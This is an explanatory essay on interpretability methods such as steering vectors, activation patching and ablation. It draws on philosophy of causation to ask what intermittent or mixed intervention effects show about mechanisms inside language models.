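# What partial and noisy intervention effects can establish about mechanisms inside neural networks

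## How researchers change a network's activations and measure the result

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs, by identifying the parts inside them and what those parts do. Chris Olah coined the name, and according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), it first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020.

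Much of the field's evidence comes from interventions. A researcher changes some of the numbers that a network computes between input and output, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output changes. Reading those numbers is not enough, because they can contain information that contributes nothing to the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

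Interventions often have inconsistent effects. The same change may alter the output for one prompt but not the next, or work in only a few layers. Working out what such results can establish about the network's inner workings is partly a problem about causation in general, but we first need to define some terms.

### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Words can be split in odd ways. For example, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026, *PatchLens*). A transformer, the standard design for language models, first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

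The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several units called heads, which bring information from one token position to another. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, can write the whole update in one line:

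h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ for one token position. The running sum at that position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model's software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one.

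*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever enters it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector added at layer 10 is therefore available to every later layer. Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a change at one token can affect later tokens but not earlier ones.

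### Building and adding a steering vector

Suppose a researcher wants a model to express some property more strongly, say honesty. The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts, one showing the property and one lacking it. The researcher runs them all, records the activation at a chosen layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation over the positive set) − (mean activation over the negative set)

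This is the difference of means, and v is the steering vector. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves whatever differs between them on average, including differences nobody intended. If the honest prompts are also longer, for example, part of v may reflect length. The negative set can hold either the opposite of the property or an arbitrary mix of other material. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) treats these as two separate constructions because they can give different vectors.

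To steer, the researcher runs the model on a new prompt and replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The researcher also has to choose the tokens that receive the addition. In the setup of *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), with 50 positive and 50 negative samples behind each vector, the addition takes place at every step of generation.

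An example with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Let the two positive prompts give (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), with mean (2, 1, 1). Let the two negative prompts give (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 0), with mean (0, 2, 1). Then

v = (2, 1, 1) − (0, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 0)

Suppose a new prompt has activation h = (1, 1, 3) and the network's preference for "yes" over "no" is the first number minus the third. Without steering, the preference is 1 − 3 = −2, so the answer is "no". At α = 0.5, the activation becomes (2, 0.5, 3) and the preference rises to −1, so the answer is still "no". At α = 2, the activation becomes (5, −1, 3) and the preference rises to +2, so the answer changes to "yes".

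Two things in this toy case carry over to real experiments. First, the preference moved at both strengths, but someone looking only at the printed answer would have recorded no effect at α = 0.5. Second, v is an average and may not describe any single pair of prompts well. Pairing the prompts in order gives the differences (3, 0, −2) and (1, −2, 2), which are nearly perpendicular even though their mean is exactly v.

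The toy case is also unrealistic because its readout is so simple that steering shifts the preference by 2α for every prompt. In a real network, the altered activation passes through many more layers, and their response depends on what else is in the residual stream, so the shift can vary from prompt to prompt.

### Patching and ablation

Patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it. The experiment uses two prompts and three runs. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The first run saves activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, the second uses the Colosseum prompt unchanged, and the third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved activation was enough, in that context, to carry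 the difference between the prompts. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. They also distinguish two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the activation is necessary for it, and the two tests can disagree.

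Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution and observing what breaks, much as neuroscientists study lesions. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the dataset mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes adding random noise as partial ablation, unlike methods that replace the value entirely. Ablation is less specific than patching. An activation in the Colosseum prompt may encode that the sentence is English, that it concerns a place and that the place is the Colosseum, and deleting the activation disturbs the output if any of these matters.

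### Baselines and effects

Every one of these methods needs a comparison. Let m(x) be some measurement of the output on input x, such as the probability of a word. The baseline is m(x) in a run without the intervention. The per-input effect is the difference that the intervention makes on that same input:

Δ(x) = m(x with the intervention) − m(x without it)

The average effect over n stated inputs is the mean of these differences:

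average effect = [Δ(x₁) + Δ(x₂) + … + Δ(xₙ)] / n

The order of subtraction is a convention. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number in their formula means the intervention lowered the measurement.

Researchers can run a network on the same input twice, once with the intervention and once without. This gives them an advantage over medical researchers, who can't observe one patient at the same moment both with and without a drug and so have to estimate an average effect across groups. If m is a logit or a probability, researchers can directly observe the intervention's effect on each input by comparing the two runs. When m is a sampled answer, the runs may also differ by chance, so researchers need repeated samples to distinguish the effect from random variation.

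Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Each test question has two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour they want. Their m is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other, computed for each question with and without steering. They report the mean shift in m and the share of questions on which the shift is negative. The share can distinguish interventions that have the same mean shift. Effects of +4, +3, +1, 0 and −3 on five questions average +1, as do five effects of exactly +1, but only the first set includes a negative shift.

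An untouched run is sometimes the wrong baseline, or not the only one needed, because removing any sizeable group of components from a network does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore ablate the components they suspect, separately ablate a random group with the same number and types of components, and count as the effect only the accuracy loss beyond that caused by the random ablation. In steering experiments, a control vector serves as this second baseline. The experimenter adds it in the same way, but it lacks the content under test.

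### What counts as a mechanism

Many philosophers of science now share a definition of "mechanism" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls minimal. A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, the parts include the sun, the earth and the gases of the atmosphere, and their activities are emitting and absorbing radiation. The organisation matters because the gases have to surround the earth to trap its heat.

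Induction heads are a well-studied example of a mechanism in transformers. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with induction heads raises the probability of "sat". The parts are attention heads, and their activities are finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and promoting the word that came after it. The parts are also organised: one head depends on what another has already added to the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

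Showing that a network's output depends on its input is much less than showing the mechanism that connects them. A model that continues "The cat" with "sat" shows such a dependence, but so would a model that had memorised the sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that many different algorithms can compute the same function, so success at a task doesn't show how the network carries it out. A steering result alone has the same limitation. The experimenter supplies a vector at layer 13 instead of a word at the start, and the output changes. Given a proper intervention, that is evidence of causation, but it doesn't show how the layers after 13 produce the change.

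Researchers disagree about how much of the path from input to output an explanation must cover. Mueller and colleagues want a complete causal graph of the whole path. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that induction heads explain only part of the path by this standard, and that the field has not widely adopted the standard. A looser one seems reasonable for most purposes, as long as anyone who claims a mechanism can identify some parts and say what they do.

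An influential definition from 2000 required a mechanism to produce regular changes. Philosophers deliberately dropped this requirement from the minimal definition to allow for mechanisms that work irregularly or only once. This matters for partial results because an effect that appears only occasionally can still have a mechanism behind it, although that mechanism is harder to establish.

### Three kinds of irregularity

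The first kind concerns trials. Braun and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B at layer 13. The average effect was positive, but steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Effects also vary by layer, and in patching they have to. Suppose two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only in the landmark. Swapping the landmark's activations before the first layer is equivalent to changing the landmark in the prompt, so the answer changes completely. Swapping them after the last layer doesn't affect the next word, because the model computes that word only from the activation at the final position. The effect has to disappear somewhere in between, as attention carries information about the landmark to the end of the prompt. Researchers therefore usually repeat the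 intervention across layers and plot the results.

The result also depends on the steering strength, α. Too small an α leaves the answer unchanged, as in the three-number example, and too large an α ruins the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a simplified transformer, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, and they found the same pattern in tests on eleven language models. The peak occurs at a different α for different prompts, so a fixed strength can be right for one prompt and wrong for another, which can make an effect of strength look like irregularity across trials.

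All three can meet in one experiment. When Anthropic researchers injected the vector for a concept into a Claude model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought, the model reported and correctly named the concept on only about one trial in five, even at the best layer and strength. Someone who reads that figure might take it to support any of four claims:

1. Adding the vector changes the output.
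2. The change depends on the content the vector is named for, and not just on the activations having been disturbed.
3. Activations with that content which the network produces by itself, on ordinary input, have the same influence.
4. Identified components carry the influence from the activation to the output.

Only claim 4 describes a mechanism. How much can an effect that appears on one trial in five do for each of them?

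## What a change in output proves about causes

Claim 1, that adding the vector changes the output, is a causal claim. Whether one trial in five is enough to support it depends on what a cause is. The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that causes are things one could in principle use to change their effects, an account that fits these experiments closely. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

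### Woodward's conditions

Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, quotes Woodward's definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while other interventions hold the other variables under study fixed at some value. A change under one such intervention, with one setting of the other variables, is therefore enough for X to count as a direct cause of Y.

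Not every way of changing X counts as an intervention. Let I be whatever the experimenter does to X. Woodward requires four things of it:

1. I causes X.
2. I works as a switch: while it is on, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
3. I changes Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

A drug trial shows what these conditions exclude. Let X be the drug in a patient's body and Y the patient's recovery. If patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug, assigning the treatment does not control X, so it is not a switch. If doctors give the drug mostly to healthier patients, treatment is not independent of other causes of recovery. If being handed a pill raises patients' spirits and this cures them, treatment leads to recovery even if the drug does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of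 Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives this placebo effect as its example of a route that a proper intervention must not use.

Steering meets the requirement that I causes X, since the experimenter's code adds αv to the activation. Independence is also easy to secure by running the same prompts with and without the vector, so that the runs otherwise differ only through random sampling. A careless design could still violate independence, for example by steering one set of prompts and using an easier set as the baseline.

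Woodward's definition is about setting a variable, but steering only shifts it, so steering does not work as a switch. With the vector v = (2, −1, 0) from the earlier example and α = 2, steering moves one prompt's activation from (1, 1, 3) to (5, −1, 3) and another's from (−3, 0, 1) to (1, −2, 1). The two activations are as far apart as before, so they still depend on the prompt. Patching and mean ablation remove that dependence because they overwrite the activation with a value the experimenter chooses.

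Adding αv to an activation h produces a value that depends on h, but this hardly matters for a single prompt. The prompt fixes h, so comparing the runs with and without the addition shows what happens when the activation is h + αv instead of h. The starting value matters more when effects are averaged over prompts. If Y depends linearly on X, the same shift in X always produces the same change in Y. But suppose Y switches from 0 to 1 when X passes 3. Adding 2 to X then changes Y for a prompt that starts at 2, but not for prompts that start at 0 or 5. An average over these prompts mixes comparisons with different starting points, so a regular dependence can look intermittent.

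The condition that rules out other routes is the hardest to assess, because the answer depends on what X is. If X is the whole activation at the steered layer and positions, steering meets the condition, since the added vector can affect the output only through the activation it changed. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about concepts such as honesty, refusal, or the thought of an ocean. If the vector also carries information about prompt length, it may change the output through that, much as the pill worked through the patient's mood. A steering experiment always intervenes on the activation, but this doesn't establish that it intervenes on the concept.

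The same distinction helps with an objection that Baumgartner raises against Woodward. To learn that an intervention I causes X, one would have to intervene on I, which takes another intervention whose effect also needs checking, and so on forever. Baumgartner argues that neither prior causal knowledge nor simple assumption can stop this regress. Whatever its force in general, the regress is not much of a practical problem for activations, because nobody needs a further experiment to find out what adding a vector at layer 13 does to layer 13. A network's code specifies which numbers each layer computes from which others, but no such specification exists for concepts.

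Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) used Woodward's account to reach a much more pessimistic verdict in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. In the experiments they examined, researchers scrambled the attention weights in text classifiers or set them to zero, and the predictions often stayed the same. Grimsley and her co-authors argued that the experimenters could not hold all the other variables constant, because the attention layer takes its input from earlier layers, and concluded that causal explanation from attention weights was impossible.

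This seems too strong. Overwriting a weight partway through a run leaves earlier layers unchanged and affects later layers only through the overwritten weight, which Woodward's conditions permit. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same account to language models and regard interventions as the best available way to uncover the models' causal structure. The pessimistic argument is still partly right, because the rest of the network trained together with the original attention weights, so the edited network may be in a state it would never reach by itself. That is a reason to doubt claim 3, about natural states, but not claim 1.

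### What one trial in five is enough for

Suppose a model names the injected concept on 20 of 100 trials with an injection and on none of 100 trials without one. If the injection made no difference, the chance that all 20 reports would fall among the injected trials is about one in three million. So the injection raises the probability of a correct report from about 0 to about 0.2. Woodward's definition covers changes in probability, so the 80 failures don't count against the claim that the injection causes correct reports. Similarly, striking a dry match causes it to light even though damp matches fail to. Woodward does require the change to be repeatable, so a single strange output would not be enough, but a rate of one in five would be if it recurred whenever someone reran the experiment.

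This establishes claim 1 and very little else. A 20% success rate could mean that every trial had a one-in-five chance of success, or that the injection always worked on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. Repeating each prompt many times would distinguish the two. The overall rate also doesn't show what would happen at a different strength, or which property of the vector matters.

White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, make a similar complaint about explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a bank's system rejects a loan application from Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him at $35,000. The decision does depend on his income, but the system might ignore income entirely below $35,000, or it might have accepted him at $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and Garcez argue that such facts explain little without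 an equation relating the outcome to its causes over a range of values. An intervention's success rate at the best layer and strength is also an isolated fact of this kind.

### Inputs that the vector helps and inputs that it harms

An intervention may have no effect on some trials, a positive effect on others, and a negative effect on still others. Philosophers disagree about whether something with opposite effects in different circumstances should be called a cause.

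Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* traces the strict view to Nancy Cartwright, who proposed in 1979 that C causes E only if C raises the probability of E in every background context. A context fixes all the other causes of E except those that C itself brings about. Brian Skyrms relaxed this in 1980, requiring only that C raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. Ellery Eells kept the strict requirement but applied it to one population at a time. He called a factor a mixed cause in a population, rather than a positive or negative one, if it raises the probability in some of that population's contexts and lowers it in others.

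John Dupré thought that C causes E if E is more likely with C than without it in a sample that represents the whole population, even if C makes E less likely for some of its members. In *Probabilistic Causality* (Dupré 1990), he supposes that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by twelve on average but protects a few people because of their constitution. On the strict view, "smoking causes lung cancer" would then be false. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, nobody would have good reason to believe the statement now, and the strict view would support the tobacco industry.

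Here is how the views divide over a steering vector. Imagine two equally large groups of inputs, and let Y be the model giving an honest answer. In group A, steering raises the probability of honesty from 0.4 to 0.8. In group B, it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4. The average effect is

(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.2) = +0.1

Dupré would call the vector a cause of honesty. Cartwright would not, because the vector doesn't increase honesty in group B. Eells would call its effect mixed overall, since it is positive in group A and negative in group B. The vector meets Woodward's minimal condition because its effect in group A is enough.

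Now change only the proportions of the two groups:

| Share of inputs in group A | Average effect | Verdict by the average | Verdict by every context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.10 | causes honesty | mixed |
| 1/3 | 0 | neither causes nor prevents it | mixed |
| 1/5 | −0.08 | prevents honesty | mixed |

The network and the vector are the same in all three rows. Eells used a similar case against Dupré, in which smoking protects people who exercise from heart attacks but harms people who don't. Whether smoking causes or prevents heart attacks on average then depends on how many people exercise. Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Dupré accepted this consequence and did not find it strange. Smoking might also have prevented heart disease if human biochemistry had been different, and he saw no reason why our habits should matter less than our biochemistry.

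Dupré also argued that nobody could check the strict condition. With 31 relevant factors, each present or absent, there are more than two billion contexts. That is comparable to the human population, so many contexts would contain one person or none. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can measure the effect on each input separately. Braun and colleagues found reversals for every behaviour they tested, so none of their vectors would count as a cause on the strict view if each question is its own context. Researchers still can't show that a vector passes the strict test, because the list of possible prompts has no end.

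According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, the dispute is mostly about how to use the word "cause", since Dupré and Eells agree about which factors are relevant to which effects. Weinberger takes a similar view. Once researchers have excluded other explanations for a correlation, C is relevant to E if it changes E's probability against at least one background. The size and direction of that change are further facts to measure. By this standard, the vector in the middle row of the table is causally relevant even though its average effect is zero. An average effect is a fact about a stated set of inputs, and it can mislead if treated as a fact about the vector alone or as the effect on a typical input.

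### How each claim can be true while the next is false

None of these views justifies more than claim 1, because they all concern whether the vector makes a difference, not how it does. A hypothetical case shows how the four claims differ.

Suppose researchers build a refusal vector from harmful and harmless requests. When they add it while a model processes harmless requests, the model refuses some of them. Claim 1 is true, but Claim 2 may be false, because random vectors of the same length might produce just as many refusals. The model may tend to refuse whenever something badly disturbs its activations.

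Suppose instead that random vectors have no such effect, so the refusals depend on the content of this vector. Claim 3 can still be false. When the model receives an actually harmful request, its activations might hardly move in the vector's direction, and it might refuse through some other mechanism. The intervention would then cause refusals through a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't use.

Suppose that harmful requests do move the activations in that direction, and that cancelling the movement stops the refusals, so Claim 3 is true. The researchers then name two attention heads in layer 18 as the components that carry the influence to the output. When someone ablates both heads, the model refuses exactly as before, because other components carry the influence. Claim 4 is false of the heads they named, even though some mechanism must exist.

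Millière and Buckner list three criteria for saying that an activation represents something, and these divide up in a similar way. The activation must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of getting the thing wrong. They add that mere disturbance should not be able to explain the change in behaviour, which is the worry behind claim 2. The capacity for error has to be tested on activations that the network produces without intervention. If a harmless question about how to kill a computer process moves the activations in the refusal direction, and the model refuses for that reason, the network has misrepresented the request. Adding the vector by hand can't show this, because any mistake would be the experimenter's.

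### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often cross these gaps without stating their assumptions. Their argument uses the idea of identification from econometrics, where a causal conclusion is identified if the data and stated assumptions together single it out. Suppose patching an activation changes the model's answer, and a researcher infers that the model normally uses the patched pathway. This inference assumes the patch did not activate a parallel pathway that is usually dormant. A large patching effect is no evidence for this assumption, since the dormant pathway could have produced the effect.

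Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas of the field. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None directly tested whether an assumption was false, though three partly analysed how sensitive their results were. Five papers treated a score, such as how faithfully a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support by itself, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept scores and assumptions separate, and both were about how such scores can mislead.

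A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of them gave a score instead of an argument about identification, depending on how the coders resolved disagreements.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them, so they don't offer the result as an estimate for the whole field. For the larger sample of 30, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts don't contain sections and seldom list them, so a count of zero was nearly inevitable and adds little to the zero in ten. The coders also agreed poorly about whether an abstract disclosed assumptions at all, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The full reading of ten papers is better evidence, but it only shows a habit in those ten.

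Lin and Liu's remedy doesn't depend on the counts. They propose that authors state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list their assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors would supply a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions change if the assumptions fail. In the injected-thought experiment, one such assumption is that the model reports a concept because the vector carries that concept, rather than because any strong disturbance makes it answer yes. Control vectors test this assumption. If it fails, claim 1 still holds but claim 2 does not. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory checklists.

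### Matching claims to Pearl's levels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in their own *Position* paper, propose a parallel discipline, based on the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes. They illustrate the levels with refusal:

- **Association.** Activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that one can decode refusal from the layer, but not that the layer computes it.
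- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.
- **Counterfactual.** The model complied with one particular harmful prompt, and the researcher wants to know what change to the activations would have made it refuse that time. An answer holds for that run and need not carry over to other prompts.

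Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next. Steering belongs to the level of intervention. In Pearl's notation, it shows that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where p is the probability of output y and "do" marks a value imposed from outside. Joshi and colleagues describe what this establishes as a control handle. To say that the model represents honesty is to say more, namely that v corresponds to a variable the model itself uses in computing its answer. They would want to see the vector work on new kinds of input, affect a limited part of the activation space, and combine properly with the model's other computations. They make a similar point about patching: a successful patch leaves open whether other components would have served as well.

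In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to claim more than their evidence supports. They assigned claims to levels largely by their verbs, so "encodes", for example, could suggest a counterfactual claim, but they acknowledge that authors may use such words only by convention. The study measures loose wording and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

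Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. To find out whether the model would have refused had it not judged the request harmful, a researcher first has to know which change to the activations removes that judgement and nothing else.

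### Whether this makes causes too cheap

The minimal condition is easy to meet. Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that large-scale features satisfy it just as well as fine-grained physical ones. A refusal direction and a single neuron can therefore both count as causes of the same answer.

But almost everything in a neural network meets this standard. The later layers compute the output from the residual stream, so adding nearly any vector, at nearly any strength, will shift some logit by some amount on some prompt. By this standard, a random vector and a comma in the prompt are both causes of the output. Establishing claim 1 for the honesty vector is therefore hardly a discovery. A discovery would have to concern the size, direction or pattern of the effect.

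Woodward's reply, in *Causation in Biology* (2007), is to accept that many things are causes and examine how causal relations differ. He observed that philosophers had tended to concentrate on criteria for telling causal relations from other relations. Causal relations differ in invariance, the degree to which they continue to hold when conditions change. They also differ in specificity, which is greater when the effect depends on which value the cause takes and when the cause affects few other things. A third difference is what he calls proportionality, or how well the description of the cause matches what makes the difference. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, it is true that a scarlet target made it peck, but "scarlet" is needlessly narrow. The label "Paris" on a vector is also needlessly narrow if a vector for any other capital city would have changed the output in the same way.

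These differences are matters of degree, and a partial effect can do well on one and badly on another. An effect that appears on one trial in five looks fragile, but it is also highly specific if the model names the injected concept on those trials, out of thousands of words it might have produced. A general disturbance might make a model answer yes, but it would very rarely make the model produce the right word.

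## Why steering works on some inputs and fails on others

A 20% success rate for steering can describe quite different situations. To measure this rate, an experimenter typically picks some concepts, builds a vector for each, adds it while the model answers several prompts, samples some text, and has a second model judge whether the text shows the concept. Each step can make some trials succeed and others fail, and some of the steps have nothing to do with how the network responds to the vector.

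### What goes into a success rate

Generation is partly random, so the same prompt with the same vector can succeed on one run and fail on the next. When the outcome is a single token, measuring that token's probability avoids this problem, but longer text requires repeated runs.

Whether steering works also depends on the prompt and the concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* covers 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models, with 150 concepts tested on the same 50 prompts. Depending on the model and the method of building the vector, 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded, meaning they showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The response to steering varied more between concepts than between prompts. Formatting concepts, such as using emojis or writing in uppercase, succeeded about half as often as broader ones, such as asking a clarifying question.

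The steering vector is only an estimate, because it averages over a limited sample of prompts. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), measured how quickly the estimate settles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For most of 36 datasets, a vector built from 100 pairs of examples had a similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs brought it above 0.95. Sampling error in the vector is therefore usually small with a few hundred pairs.

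Steering can fail because the experimenter reads the activations in the wrong place, and more data doesn't fix this. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from the prompt, the answer or both, using either the last token or an average over tokens. Average success ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on this choice alone.

Finally, the judge makes mistakes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, the judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on 600 outputs (a kappa of 0.83). But even a good judge can greatly overstate a low success rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. It will report a success rate of 22% when the true rate is 20%, but nearly 7% when the true rate is 2%, and in the second case almost three quarters of the reported successes will be failures.

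Scoring some unsteered outputs shows how often the judge makes this mistake, but only on ordinary text. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may score as hallucination. They therefore discarded any combination of layer and strength at which more than a few responses were not fluent.

Researchers can separate these sources because, unlike doctors in a drug trial, they can observe the effect on each input. If 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do, the drug may have helped 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 60% and harmed 40%. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases. With a network, researchers can tell these cases apart by running each input with and without steering. They can then repeat the sampling with the prompt and vector fixed, or rebuild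 the vector from new examples with everything else fixed.

### Fifty concepts with ten trials each

The spread of results across concepts is informative even without further experiments. Suppose researchers inject 50 concepts ten times each and get 100 successes in 500 trials. If every concept succeeds with probability 0.2, the observed rates will still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

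√(0.2 × 0.8 / 10) ≈ 0.13

If ten concepts always succeed and forty never do, the standard deviation is 0.4. In general, when concept i has success probability pᵢ and the researchers run n trials on each,

variance of observed rates = variance of the pᵢ + (mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

The last term is the luck of the draw, and it shrinks as n grows. The first term is the real difference between concepts.

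| True success probabilities | Standard deviation of observed rates | Concepts with no success in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for all 50 concepts | 0.13 | about 5 |
| 0.1 for 25 concepts, 0.3 for the other 25 | 0.16 | about 9 |
| 1 for ten concepts, 0 for the other forty | 0.40 | 40 |

In the top row, about five concepts would fail all ten times although nothing distinguishes them from the rest, so it is easy to read too much into single concepts. The middle row is hard to tell from the top one because, with 50 concepts, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 0.013. More trials per concept would help separate the two.

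Equal probabilities suggest that the outcome depends little on the concept. It may depend on the sampler or the prompt instead, and one mechanism may handle all the concepts in the same way. The all-or-nothing pattern is a reason to look for what the ten successful concepts have in common. The network may have suitable machinery only for those ten, or they may be the only ones for which the experimenter happened to build good vectors. Rebuilding all the vectors from new prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because a different set of successful concepts would suggest that success depended on the vectors.

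The pattern also affects how far the 20% generalises. If every concept has the same probability of success, all 500 trials help estimate the overall rate, and the standard error is about 0.02. If each concept either always succeeds or always fails, repeating it adds no information, so the researchers have only 50 observations and the standard error for a new set of concepts is about 0.06. It would therefore help to know the rate for each concept in the injected-thought experiment, as well as the overall 20%.

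### How a steady push can look intermittent

Sometimes steering has the same effect on the log-odds for every input but changes the printed answer on only some of them. If "yes" has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" on every prompt, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

- A prompt that starts at 1% has odds of 1/99. These rise to about 0.075, so the probability becomes about 7%.
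- A prompt that starts at 30% has odds of 3/7. These rise to about 3.2, so the probability becomes about 76%.

The push is the same for both kinds of prompt, but someone who samples one answer per prompt will mostly see "no" from prompts that start at 1% and "yes" from prompts that start at 30%, and may conclude that steering works only on the second kind. The difference looks even sharper if the software always prints the likelier answer, because then every prompt that starts at 30% switches and no prompt that starts at 1% does.

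*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives this picture some support. It shows mathematically that if the model represents the concept as a direction, steering should shift the log-odds by the same amount for any input. The probability should then follow an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. In tests with personas, it did so over a range of strengths.

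Steering can act the same way on every input and still change the answer on only some of them. Researchers can check for this by computing the shift in log-odds on the inputs where the answer didn't change. If the shift is as large there as elsewhere, those inputs started too far from the threshold. But a constant positive shift can't explain cases where steering makes "yes" less likely.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

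In many experiments, steering makes the intended answer less likely on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were early to document this systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. For each question, they measured the same logit difference that Braun and colleagues later used, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line relating it to strength. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended on that question and negative if it has the opposite effect.

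Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions had them. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which hid the negative slopes. In some datasets, the slopes formed two clusters instead of one broad one, which suggests that some feature of the question determines which cluster it falls into.

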